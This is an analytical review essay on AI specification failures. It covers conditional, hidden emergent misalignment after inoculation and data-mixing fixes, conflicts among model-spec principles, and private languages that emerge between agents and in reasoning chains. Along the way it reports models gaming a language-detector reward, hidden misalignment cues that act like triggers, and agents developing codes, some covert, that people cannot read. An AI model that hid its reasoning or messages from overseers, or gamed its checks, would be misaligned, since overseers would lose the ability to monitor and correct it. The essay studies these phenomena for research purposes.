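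The effect of an instruction added during training also depends on its wording. In a mathematics task where the user was always right during training, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues found that the best instructions were usually those that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four settings where they could check this. The pattern did not hold for a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

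A stated purpose may also have to be present while the model learns. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model's responses were then favourable to cheating, even when it was challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did lead models that later learned to cheat to express those views. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. So a model's favourable statements about a behaviour are a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

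### Behaviour that only appears to be gone

Retraining may remove a behaviour only in the situations the experimenter tests. Dubiński and colleagues found this with every remedy for emergent misalignment they examined. After training on the original teaching data, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they put the same questions inside a request about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The effect isn't universal, since GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

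Mixing in good data hid the misalignment without removing it. After GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Asking it to put its answer in a Python template raised the figure to 25%. In another dataset, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they included fish. A model trained on it gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

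Inoculation prompts can become triggers for the behaviour they are meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues took data that teaches a model to claim to be Hitler when a question has a certain format, and added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never made the claim, while models trained without the inoculation made it 31% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the inoculated models made the claim nearly every time. In some models, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought it back.

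These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, often ones that another model wrote. Anthropic's models instead learned by reinforcement from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Both features seem to weaken the effect. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Including reasoning in the examples also reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, but neither change removed the effect entirely.

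Changing the dataset can turn a general habit into a conditional one, with the changed feature as the new cue. Experimenters should therefore test a retrained model on inputs that resemble both the old training data and whatever they added to it. In Monster Gridworld, they could run longer episodes. For a language model trained on data from many sources, they may not know which cues to try.

### Gaps in written specifications

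Companies increasingly describe the behaviour they want in long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and use them to help produce training signals. When people or models score answers by such a document, it is part of the specification in the narrow sense. If two of its principles conflict, the scorers have to decide which takes priority. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that this gives annotators and training algorithms a lot of discretion over how to rank answers.

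In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by drawing pairs from a list of 3,307 values and having language models write requests that set one value against the other. For example, a user wants a short text, with no caveats, assuring a board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured each value.

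The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half the models score 5 and half score 2. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

Disagreement between different companies' models proves little about any one specification, since the models differed in both specification and training. The comparison among five OpenAI models is more informative. Three judge models checked their answers against the Model Spec. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. One would expect varied answers to include at least one acceptable one, so the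 higher rate suggests that some requests had no answer that clearly complied.

The examples make that plausible. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and should also avoid helping with harm. When a request could serve either research or misuse, answering may break one principle and refusing the other. In other places the Model Spec was too loose. All five models rightly refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer, so a scorer using the same standard would not reward the more helpful responses over the others.

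The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 to 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5%. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the resulting plan because nothing in it was false, while Claude objected that leaving out established science made it inaccurate. If models like these supplied the training signal, the same answer could earn a reward from one and a penalty from another, so the result of the counterfactual reward test would depend on the judge.

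Zhang and colleagues did not retrain any models, so they can't show that the wording caused the divergence. The five OpenAI models differ in size, age and training method, and some may follow the document less well than others. The direct test would be to rewrite one ambiguous principle, produce new scores with it, and retrain several models on the same requests. If their answers converged, the old wording probably caused the divergence.

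## Private languages that agents learn in training

A private language is a code or shorthand that models use successfully with one another and that people cannot readily read. Deployed models can form one just by exchanging text, but the best-studied cases arose during training. Researchers usually know exactly what those models were rewarded for, so the counterfactual reward test is easier to run on them than it was on ChatGPT's goblins.

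### Facebook's negotiating agents

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at Facebook trained agents to bargain with each other in English. Two agents see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide them. The items are worth 10 points in total to each agent, but each has its own hidden values for them, so a hat may be worth 5 points to one agent and 1 to the other. After exchanging messages, each agent separately reports the deal, and both score zero if the reports conflict.

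The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers added reinforcement learning with the agent's points as the reward. When the researchers updated both agents this way, the agents' messages diverged from human language. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* prints part of a transcript in which an agent called Bob begins an offer with "i can i i".

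A deal worth 8 points earned 8 points whether or not the messages leading to it were in good English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, is quoted in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* as saying, "There was no reward to sticking to English language". The counterfactual reward test therefore gives a tie between two visibly different ways of writing, although the designers wanted only one of them, so the drift comes from an omission in the specification.

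The training rule suggests how odd wording could build up. After a negotiation, each word the agent wrote gets a credit of roughly

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ),

where r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T − t is the word's distance from the end of the conversation, and γ is 0.95. If the average is 5 points and the agent gets 8, the last word gets a credit of 3, and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.8. The rule credits every word in a successful negotiation, including a stray repetition. A partner that is also learning can adapt to the repetition, so it need not cost either agent any points.

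To stop the drift, Lewis and colleagues updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed as the model that had learned to imitate people. They also made one update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates. Fixing the partner probably made English earn more points under the same scoring formula, because a model that had learned only from people would respond badly to garbled offers. The updates on human text added a second training signal for the wording itself.

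The trained agent's advantage over the fixed partner did not carry over to people. It averaged 7.1 points to the partner's 4.2, but only 4.3 against people, slightly less than the imitation model's 4.7. Lewis and colleagues found that their reward-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the fixed model than on people, who often walked away.

Press coverage was more dramatic. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collects headlines such as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI". In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said the researchers had stopped the agents from developing their own language because that wasn't what they had set out to study. This fits the paper, which mentions the drift only briefly, mainly to explain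 training choices. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) quotes a commentator who said Facebook ended the program because the bots had failed to negotiate. That correction goes too far, since the agents in the published experiments negotiated quite well.

It's also unclear whether the garbled messages were a private language. IBTimes UK wrote that the bots had found a quicker way to communicate, but Lewis and colleagues give no scores for the agents that drifted from English. The repeated words may have carried information about the offer, or the agents may have reached deals despite them. Swapping messages between negotiations would have helped settle this, because deals should get worse if the messages mattered.

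### Codes for pictures

Facebook's agents started with English. In a referential game, the agents start with symbols that have no meaning, and one agent has to use them to tell the other which picture to pick. The version in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) works like this:

1. Two agents, a sender and a receiver, see the same two pictures of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet.
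2. The sender also sees which picture is the target, and chooses one symbol from a fixed vocabulary.
3. The receiver gets the symbol, sees the pictures in random order, and picks one.
4. If it picks the target, both agents earn a reward of 1.

At first the symbols are random, and training strengthens the choices that lead to success. Lazaridou and colleagues wanted the symbols to have meanings as words do, so that one might stand for beavers. They couldn't tell whether this had happened, so they also tried a harder version in which the sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same two things.

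In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both versions with pictures of 463 kinds of object. An image classifier turned each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the agents received instead of the picture. After training, the researchers replaced these lists with random numbers, which depict nothing. The table gives the percentage of games the agents won, where guessing would win 50%.

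| Training game | Tested on the same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents see the same pictures | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Each agent sees different pictures | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Noise contains no objects such as beavers or bayonets, so the code can evidently work without them. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target within each pair of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The symbols therefore seem to mark a difference between the two inputs, as "the darker one" would, rather than name what either input is.

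Agents that can win on noise may still have used the objects in real pictures, just as a classifier that can use a background may still use an animal's shape. A second measurement, of which pictures each agent represented as similar, makes it more likely that the agents ignored the objects. In the same-picture game, the two agents' patterns of similarity had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those of the original classifier. The similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the classifier to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

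Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the images. That is probably right, but the code was still partly related to the objects. Agents from the same-picture game won 72% of games with different pictures, so they must have relied on something that different pictures of a beaver share. The classifier had learned to recognise objects, so the agents could get such information from its numbers.

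This behaviour is best classified as a learned shortcut. Within a training round, a symbol based on a low-level feature looks exactly like one based on the object, and the reward is correct in both cases if the receiver picks the right picture. The two rules produce different results only when the pictures change, and performance then fell from 100% to 72%. In Facebook's case, by contrast, anyone who read the training conversations could see the unwanted behaviour.

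The remedy for a shortcut is different data, and the different-picture game provided some. It helped a little, making the sender's representations of pictures of the same object more alike than in the easier game. But agents learned the harder game in only 19 of 100 training runs, compared with 96 of 100 for the easier one, and the best agents could still communicate about noise.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) finds the noise result unsurprising, because agents could easily succeed by computing something like a hash code, a short fingerprint of a picture's low-level content. This is a shortcut for researchers who wanted words, but it might be good enough for an engineer who only needed two programs to agree on a picture.

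### Constraints that produce word-like codes

OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, from 2017 like the Facebook study, shows how much the code that agents invent depends on the set-up. The agents move around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each has a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark. They share one reward and can broadcast abstract symbols. The agents often invented codes that the researchers didn't want, and the account describes three of them and the change that removed each.

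Some agents repeated a single symbol with gaps, rather like Morse code. After the researchers added a small penalty for each utterance and a preference for finishing quickly, the agents developed a larger vocabulary.

Other agents used one symbol for a whole sentence, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". With three agents, two actions and three landmarks, such a code needs 18 symbols, while separate words need only eight. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, give the rule that discouraged this. If the agents have used symbol k a total of n_k times among n symbols, using it again adds the logarithm of

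n_k / (α + n − 1)

to the reward, where α is a constant. With a small α and a large n, a symbol that makes up 20% of all use adds about −1.6, and one that makes up 1% adds about −4.6. It therefore pays to reuse a few common symbols in combination.

The third code referred to landmarks by position, with symbols for "left-most" or "top-most". OpenAI called this "very inventive" but expected it to cause problems if the layout of the world changed. The researchers gave each agent its own random orientation, so that the left-most landmark could differ between agents, and the agents began to refer to landmarks by colour.

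The first two codes came from omissions in the specification, since they satisfied the original reward and disappeared when the researchers changed the scoring. "Left-most" was closer to a shortcut. It depended on the agents sharing one set of directions, and changing the environment was enough to remove it.

With these constraints, the agents used separate symbols for actions, colours and one another. They also left out what was clear from context, so when there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it. The researchers could work out what the symbols stood for and label them in English.

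Early results suggested that only codes with this kind of structure worked in new situations. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two agents, each with 64 symbols, developed an unstructured code for the properties of objects. They did perfectly on familiar objects but got both requested properties right for only 25.6% of new ones. A much smaller vocabulary and tighter limits on memory led to a structured code, which raised that figure to 74.4%.

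In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that unstructured codes can generalise too if the training examples are varied enough. Their sender described an object with several attributes, and the receiver had to reconstruct it. In one version, with two attributes of 100 possible values each, the researchers held back a tenth of the 10,000 combinations for testing. When the set of objects was large, the agents described these new combinations almost perfectly.

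Chaabouni and colleagues measured structure partly by checking whether each position in a message depended on only one attribute, as in "red triangle". A perfectly structured code would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 among codes that were more than 98% accurate on new combinations. They found a significant link between structure and generalisation in only four of 141 settings, about as many as chance would produce with three measures and a 1% threshold.

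One of the better codes was partly structured and used three-symbol messages. The receiver could identify the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was useless by itself but resolved the cases that the other two left ambiguous.

The unstructured codes may have had a kind of structure that the three measures miss. But *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), which takes the other side of this debate, acknowledges that experiments with hand-designed languages also found unstructured ones that generalised well, sometimes better than structured ones.

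When Chaabouni and colleagues kept a sender fixed and trained a new receiver, the receiver learned structured codes faster, with correlations between structure and learning speed of up to 0.87. A code that is hard for people to read is therefore likely to be harder for other models to learn too.

These results matter for diagnosis because they separate two faults that look alike to an observer. In the noise experiment, the agents' code did not capture what the researchers cared about. Many of Chaabouni's codes did capture the right attributes, even in combinations the agents had never met, but were hard to read. Such a code is unexpected but acceptable if the designers only want the agents to communicate. If people also need to read it, the reward should have included that requirement.

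### Reasoning that mixes languages

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and uses it to produce its answer. If training scores only the answer, the wording of this text can drift in much the same way as the wording of messages between agents.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example because its reward was simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The developers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. A correct answer in the right format earned the same reward whether the reasoning was in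 English, Chinese or both.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

number of words in the target language / total number of words.

Reasoning earns a reward equal to the fraction of its words that are in English, so 900 English words out of 1,000 earn 0.9. DeepSeek-AI reports that this reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

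The reduction is more informative than the improvement in readability, because removing language mixing should not hurt performance if the mixing is pure clutter. Other studies also found that performance was worse when models kept to one language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces English–Chinese mixing to reinforcement learning and reports that models did significantly better on a set of mathematics problems when free to mix than when held to one language. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on German problems never kept to German in its reasoning. A consistency reward raised the rate at which it did so to as much as 99.9%, but performance fell.

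*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* concludes that mixing is "a deliberate strategy", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Blocking a habit while a model is running could hurt performance even if the habit never had an advantage, because the model has had no chance to learn to work without it. The training experiments avoid this problem, but their results may have a more mundane explanation. Models have seen far more English and Chinese than most other languages, so a model that has to reason in German may do worse because its German is weaker.

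*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more language mixing on harder problems, mostly in the reasoning, while the answers tended to stay in the user's language. This could mean that switching languages helps the model, or that the model loses its usual style when a problem is difficult. Either way, mixed text is barely private, since anyone who knows both languages can read it.

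Models can also game the consistency reward. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that earned one reward for keeping to the target language and another when a stronger model judged its reasoning to be good. It wrote reasoning full of English and Chinese, with just enough of the target language to satisfy an automatic detector. The consistency reward was meant to repair an omission, but it produced an ordinary specification failure because training favoured the unwanted behaviour.

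### Does illegible reasoning help?

Some models' reasoning contains passages that are unreadable in any language. A comment on *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The three main explanations for such passages make different predictions.

| Explanation | If someone deletes the passage | If someone rewrites it in plain language | Other evidence to look for |
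|---|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, but the text gets longer | More common where length has a cost |
| By-product that nothing penalised | Little change | Little change | Differs between training runs |
| Noise from a faulty set-up | Little change or an improvement | Little change or an improvement | Disappears when the same model runs elsewhere |

When a model's reasoning looks like a private language, noise is the explanation to check first, as a dispute over DeepSeek-R1 shows. In 2025, Jose reported that reasoning models sometimes produce illegible reasoning, with R1 among the worst. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o rated how illegible its reasoning was. In the data from the original host,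 20.3% of the texts scored 7 or more, while the highest score in the rerun was 5.

R1 also answered correctly slightly more often in the rerun, 40.5% of the time compared with 36.6%. On the questions that had originally produced the most garbled text, its error rate fell from 78% to 48% on the new host. The first host had probably been running a damaged version of the model, so most of the gibberish was not something R1 had learned in training. Jose found this convincing and accepted that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims.

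Jose also reasonably replied that illegible reasoning could be worse than clear reasoning and still better than none. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites Jose's finding that removing the illegible parts considerably harmed performance. This counts against the view that such passages do nothing, but deletion also removes any readable fragments inside the passage and leaves the model with a broken text unlike any it produced in training. Replacing the passage with filler of the same length would be a useful control.

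Even if a passage helps a model, it may not describe the steps the model took. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied models on school mathematics and checked each written step as well as the answer. Training on clean reasoning substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike those in training, but on those problems a correct answer could still follow invalid steps. Investigators have to test separately whether a passage helps and whether it means what it appears to mean.

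Compression is the most popular explanation, and it clearly happens when messages are penalized. OpenAI's 2017 agents were penalized for every utterance and left out words that context made unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had no such penalty, and its reasoning grew longer throughout training. Chaabouni's codes were not compact either. In the larger games, agents could learn to communicate only when there were several times as many possible messages as meanings, about six times as many on average. o3's "disclaim disclaim" is also hard to explain as compression. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives* reports a small experiment that counts against compression too, but offers it only as quick thoughts.

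Belshaw (2026), in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, prints reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and leans towards calling it compression. Belshaw reports that the models sometimes used invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long stretches of reinforcement learning, and returned to normal language when answering people. The sample seems to come from a card puzzle. Abbreviations such as "8♥→CELL" save space and aren't hard to work out, but compression doesn't explain the rows of skulls or a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH", so the passage may need more than one explanation.

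The by-product explanation has a plausible mechanism. DeepSeek's training method samples 16 answers to a question and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers are right, every word in those four gets a credit of about 1.7, and every word in the other 12 about −0.6. A useless phrase that happens to occur more often in right answers therefore becomes more common. A stray repetition could become more common in the same way in Facebook's negotiations.

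DeepSeek penalised R1-Zero for moving away from a reference model, which should limit such drift. But the penalty had a very small weight, and the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty could slow the drift but not pull the model back to where it started.

Sullivan and Koller tested for drift more directly. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer or by imitation of worked solutions, with five runs per model for each method. They showed parts of the reasoning, without the question, to other models, which had to guess what answer the trained model would give. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there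 was almost no difference.

They think this is because Qwen could already do much of the task and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of solving the problems. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on three models and one dataset, and the drift was much milder than in the strangest examples from large models.

Their result on separate runs is more informative. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following the reasoning of copies from other runs than the imitation-trained models were. If odd wording were the most efficient way to reason about these problems, one might expect different runs to arrive at similar wording. The differences between runs are easier to explain if the wording is a by-product of training, though there could be several equally good ways to compress the same reasoning.

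If illegible text is a by-product, penalising it should cost little. Sullivan and Koller argue that the cost is unavoidable, and prove that any fixed limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The proof is correct for their definition of drift, but the definition covers more than wording. It measures how far the model's whole output, *including its answers*, departs from what people would write:

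drift = average over prompts of KL(human output ‖ model output),

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and give one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A model that reasons in exactly the same words but is right 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.2. If its accuracy rises to 99.99% with the same reasoning, its drift rises to about 3.0, and drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this effect. They reply that if people's reasoning on a hard problem leads to the wrong answer, a model that writes the same reasoning and then answers correctly must be using the words differently.

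A model could also write a correct argument in plain English that few people would have thought of, and the theorem's definition of drift would include it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that readable reasoning has to be worse, and the paper reports no experiments that test it. DeepSeek's slight loss of performance is better evidence of how much readability hurts reasoning, at least for a model of that size that mixes languages.

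## Private languages between deployed language models

Language models can also develop a shorthand after training, when their weights no longer change. When two agents exchange messages, each message is added to the text that the other reads before replying, so the agents can pick up a code by in-context learning, much as Gopher picked up the habit of asking about unknowns from ten sample dialogues.

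In the Facebook negotiations, training changed the models' weights. A deployed model's weights stay fixed while its context grows, because the context includes the prompt, the conversation so far and any notes the agent has saved. Such an agent has "learned" a code if it was unlikely to use the code at the start of the conversation and is likely to use it later. An investigator can check this by deleting the conversation and the notes. If the agent goes back to English, it had learned the code from the context. If a fresh copy uses the code in its first message, the habit came from training.

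"Specification" also needs adapting, because no training signal scores these messages and so the counterfactual reward test can't be run unchanged. The nearest equivalent to a reward is the prompt plus whatever the task discourages, such as taking too long. The agents' memory of earlier exchanges takes the place of training data. An investigator can ask whether a readable message would have served the stated task better or worse than the coded one. The answer may explain why a code appeared in one conversation, but earlier training still affects how readily a model forms codes.

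### A task that favours short messages

The best controlled evidence comes from Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, an open-source platform for studying how language models develop codes. Their SaveVeyru scenario works like this:

1. A Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, falls ill on Earth.
2. One agent is with the Veyru and can observe its symptoms, but knows nothing about Veyru medicine.
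3. Another agent is an expert doctor who can't see the patient.
4. The two exchange messages about symptoms, treatments and their effects. The longer they take, the sicker the Veyru gets.
5. In a "postmortem" stage, the agents can agree on conventions for future cases.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a summary by some of the same researchers, adds that by default the agents can't run code or contact anything outside the simulation.

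The agents moved away from English to codes people could not understand. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the codes were compositional, meaning that each part of a message carried part of its meaning. The codes were also morphologically productive, so agents could form new words from existing parts, as English speakers do with "un-" and "-able". In an invented example, "ru" stands for red, "bo" for blue, "-k" for flashing and "-m" for steady. Agents that have used only "ruk", "rum" and "bok" could then say "bom" the first time they see a steady blue light, and other agents would understand it.

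A code developed only with pressure to be efficient, strong models, and the postmortem stage. A rough calculation suggests why the postmortem matters. Suppose an instruction takes 20 words in English and 3 in code, and the agents need 60 words to agree on the code. Each use saves 17 words, so they recover the 60 words on the fourth use. But using 60 extra words during the first emergency could kill the patient, whereas a discussion afterwards presumably does no harm.

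The codes appeared only under efficiency pressure, which is good evidence that they were an adaptation to the task. If the models' style drifted in any long conversation, the codes should have appeared without that pressure too.

### A new language or shortened English?

*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the platform, describes agents that stop using English and develop languages of their own. The results are also compatible with the agents using a shorthand for English. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that the codes depart from the models' "English prior", roughly the English the models would be expected to write without this history, but heavily abbreviated English would also depart from it. A compositional code need not be a new language either, because a shorthand that replaces each English phrase with a symbol would inherit the compositional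 structure of English.

A glossary can help show whether the code is shorthand or a new language. It is shorthand if replacing each symbol with its English equivalent produces sensible sentences, but "new language" is a better description if the reader also needs rules for order or combination that English lacks. The glossary may already exist, since the agents can agree on conventions in the postmortem. If they do so in readable English, the full transcript contains the key, and the code is private only from people who see just the later messages.

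### Passing the code on

New agents learned the codes from usage alone, without the postmortem, and took an active part in learning them. Weaker models that could not develop a code could still learn an existing one. This fits Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that, among much simpler agents, newcomers learn structured codes faster.

The spread of private languages between models also makes diagnosis harder. A weak model that starts writing in a private code may have picked up the habit from a stronger model several conversations earlier, with nothing unusual in its own training or instructions. An investigator therefore has to trace where the code first appeared. OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which new models picked up from answers written by older ones.

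Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. They say this had previously been shown only in humans. "Potential" is accurate because the process requires models to improve a code as well as pass it on. Transmission can also damage a code. In earlier experiments with artificial languages, passing a language from one group of models to the next made it easier to learn but sometimes left it with a degenerate vocabulary of a kind not seen in people.

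### What the designers forgot to ask for

In SaveVeyru, a short code serves the patient better than full English sentences. If the designers care only about the patient, the code is a good solution and at most a legitimate surprise. If they also want people to be able to follow the conversation, it is a specification failure, because the task penalized long messages but, as described, not unreadable ones. Schmidt Sciences gives several reasons to want readable messages. People may need to detect collusion, work out how the agents reached an answer, or take over from an agent partway through a task, which is impossible if they can't understand what it has already said.

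The most useful missing control is the same task with a penalty for unreadable messages. Suppose the agents lose 0.1 points per word. A 20-word English message loses 2 points and a 3-word code loses 0.3, so the code is ahead by 1.7. Deducting 2 points for each message that an outsider can't paraphrase would put English ahead by 0.3. If the agents then went back to English, or found a readable shorthand, the original problem was that nobody had asked for legibility. If they kept the code, habit or copying would be a better explanation. The outsider must not have seen the postmortem and should be hard to fool, since models have already learned to satisfy an automatic language detector while writing mostly in other languages.

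Researchers can also ask models directly for secrecy. In January 2026, another group instructed vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text, to communicate efficiently or covertly in a referential game. The models managed both, and some of the covert codes were hard for people and other models to interpret. Because the prompt requested covert codes, this is evidence that models can produce them, but not of how often they do so unasked. To measure that, one would compare the efficient condition with a neutral prompt and check whether messages became harder to read after allowing for their length.

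### Eight simulated towns

Emergence, a New York company, ran a looser experiment in which no single task dominated. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of AI agents are like exams that last minutes or hours, whereas agents in real use may run for weeks. In the first version of the experiment, they ran five simulated worlds for 15 days. The reports of private dialects come from a second, larger run, which the company published in September 2026.

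*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes the second run, which had eight worlds with the same rules and ten agents each. Seven of the worlds used a single model throughout, and the eighth used a mixture. For 16 days the agents could visit more than 34 locations and use more than 120 tools, and they received real news and New York's weather.

In three of the worlds, the share of messages that the researchers could not understand rose steeply within the first few days. It approached 55% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50% for GPT-5.5, and exceeded 40% for Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek v4 Pro reached 20%, while Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 stayed below 5% for almost the whole run. The Grok 4.3 world collapsed on the fourth day.

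The researchers worked out what some of the expressions meant. The last column of the table gives the reported count per agent per day, based on ten agents and 16 days.

| Expression | World | Meaning | Uses | Uses per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean null" | GPT-5.5 | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 | 5 |
| "Name-first" | Claude Opus 4.8 | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 | 7 |
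| "Cold read" | Mixed | An independent check used to settle a dispute | 1,472 | 9 |

The most repeated phrase was a warning that the ledger remembers, meaning that others would later hold an agent's actions against it. Fernández de Lis reports nearly 5,000 uses. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports more than 5,000 and attributes the phrase to an agent running on a Mistral model. If that agent was in the all-Mistral world, the phrase came from one of the most readable worlds, which would make repetition a poor measure of how private a language is.

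### How much the percentages can support

By these percentages, Gemini was the most cryptic model and Mistral was among the clearest. Differences in training could well be responsible, since the worlds had the same rules. But the percentages are weak evidence for a general ranking of the models, because Emergence ran each world only once, as Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. The thousands of messages from one world are not independent observations, because the agents were reading and imitating one another.

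If the model made no difference and each surviving world had an even chance of becoming hard to read, the most likely outcome would be for exactly three of the six single-model worlds to do so, with a probability of 31%. Chance could therefore easily produce the observed result, with three worlds above 40% and three at 20% or below. Five or ten runs per model would show whether Gemini's agents reliably become harder to follow than Mistral's.

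The percentages also depend on the reader. Someone who had followed the mixed world from the first day would know what a cold read was, while someone who started on the fifth day might not. A useful human baseline would be the share of messages that outsiders can't follow when they read a week of exchanges between nurses on one ward or programmers on one project. That share might also be large.

According to SmarterArticles, Emergence has published the agents' profiles, the tools, the constitution that governs each world, the configuration files and interactive replays. The claims about language depend on the full transcripts of the agents' tool use, which Emergence has announced but had not released by 23 September 2026. Outsiders can inspect the rules the agents lived under, including whether anything asked them to write for human readers. They can't yet check the count of unreadable messages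 or look for expressions that failed to spread. The quoted phrases were selected from close to 50 billion tokens, so they have the same weakness as the best strings from DALL-E 2.

### Compression, jargon or style

SmarterArticles argues that the dialects are compression, not a cipher. That explains "clean null", which is much shorter than the idea it stands for. It explains less well why a Claude agent described a text that had passed three separate outside checks as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "A paper that passed three independent reviews and improved each time" is two words shorter, and anyone can understand it.

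Another of the article's examples is a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles notes that demurrage is a charge for holding an asset, that "ghosted" is ordinary internet slang, and that a reader can work out what the parts mean. Fernández de Lis lists the same phrase among those the researchers could not decipher. Both can be right, since a reader can know every word in the sentence without knowing what the valve is.

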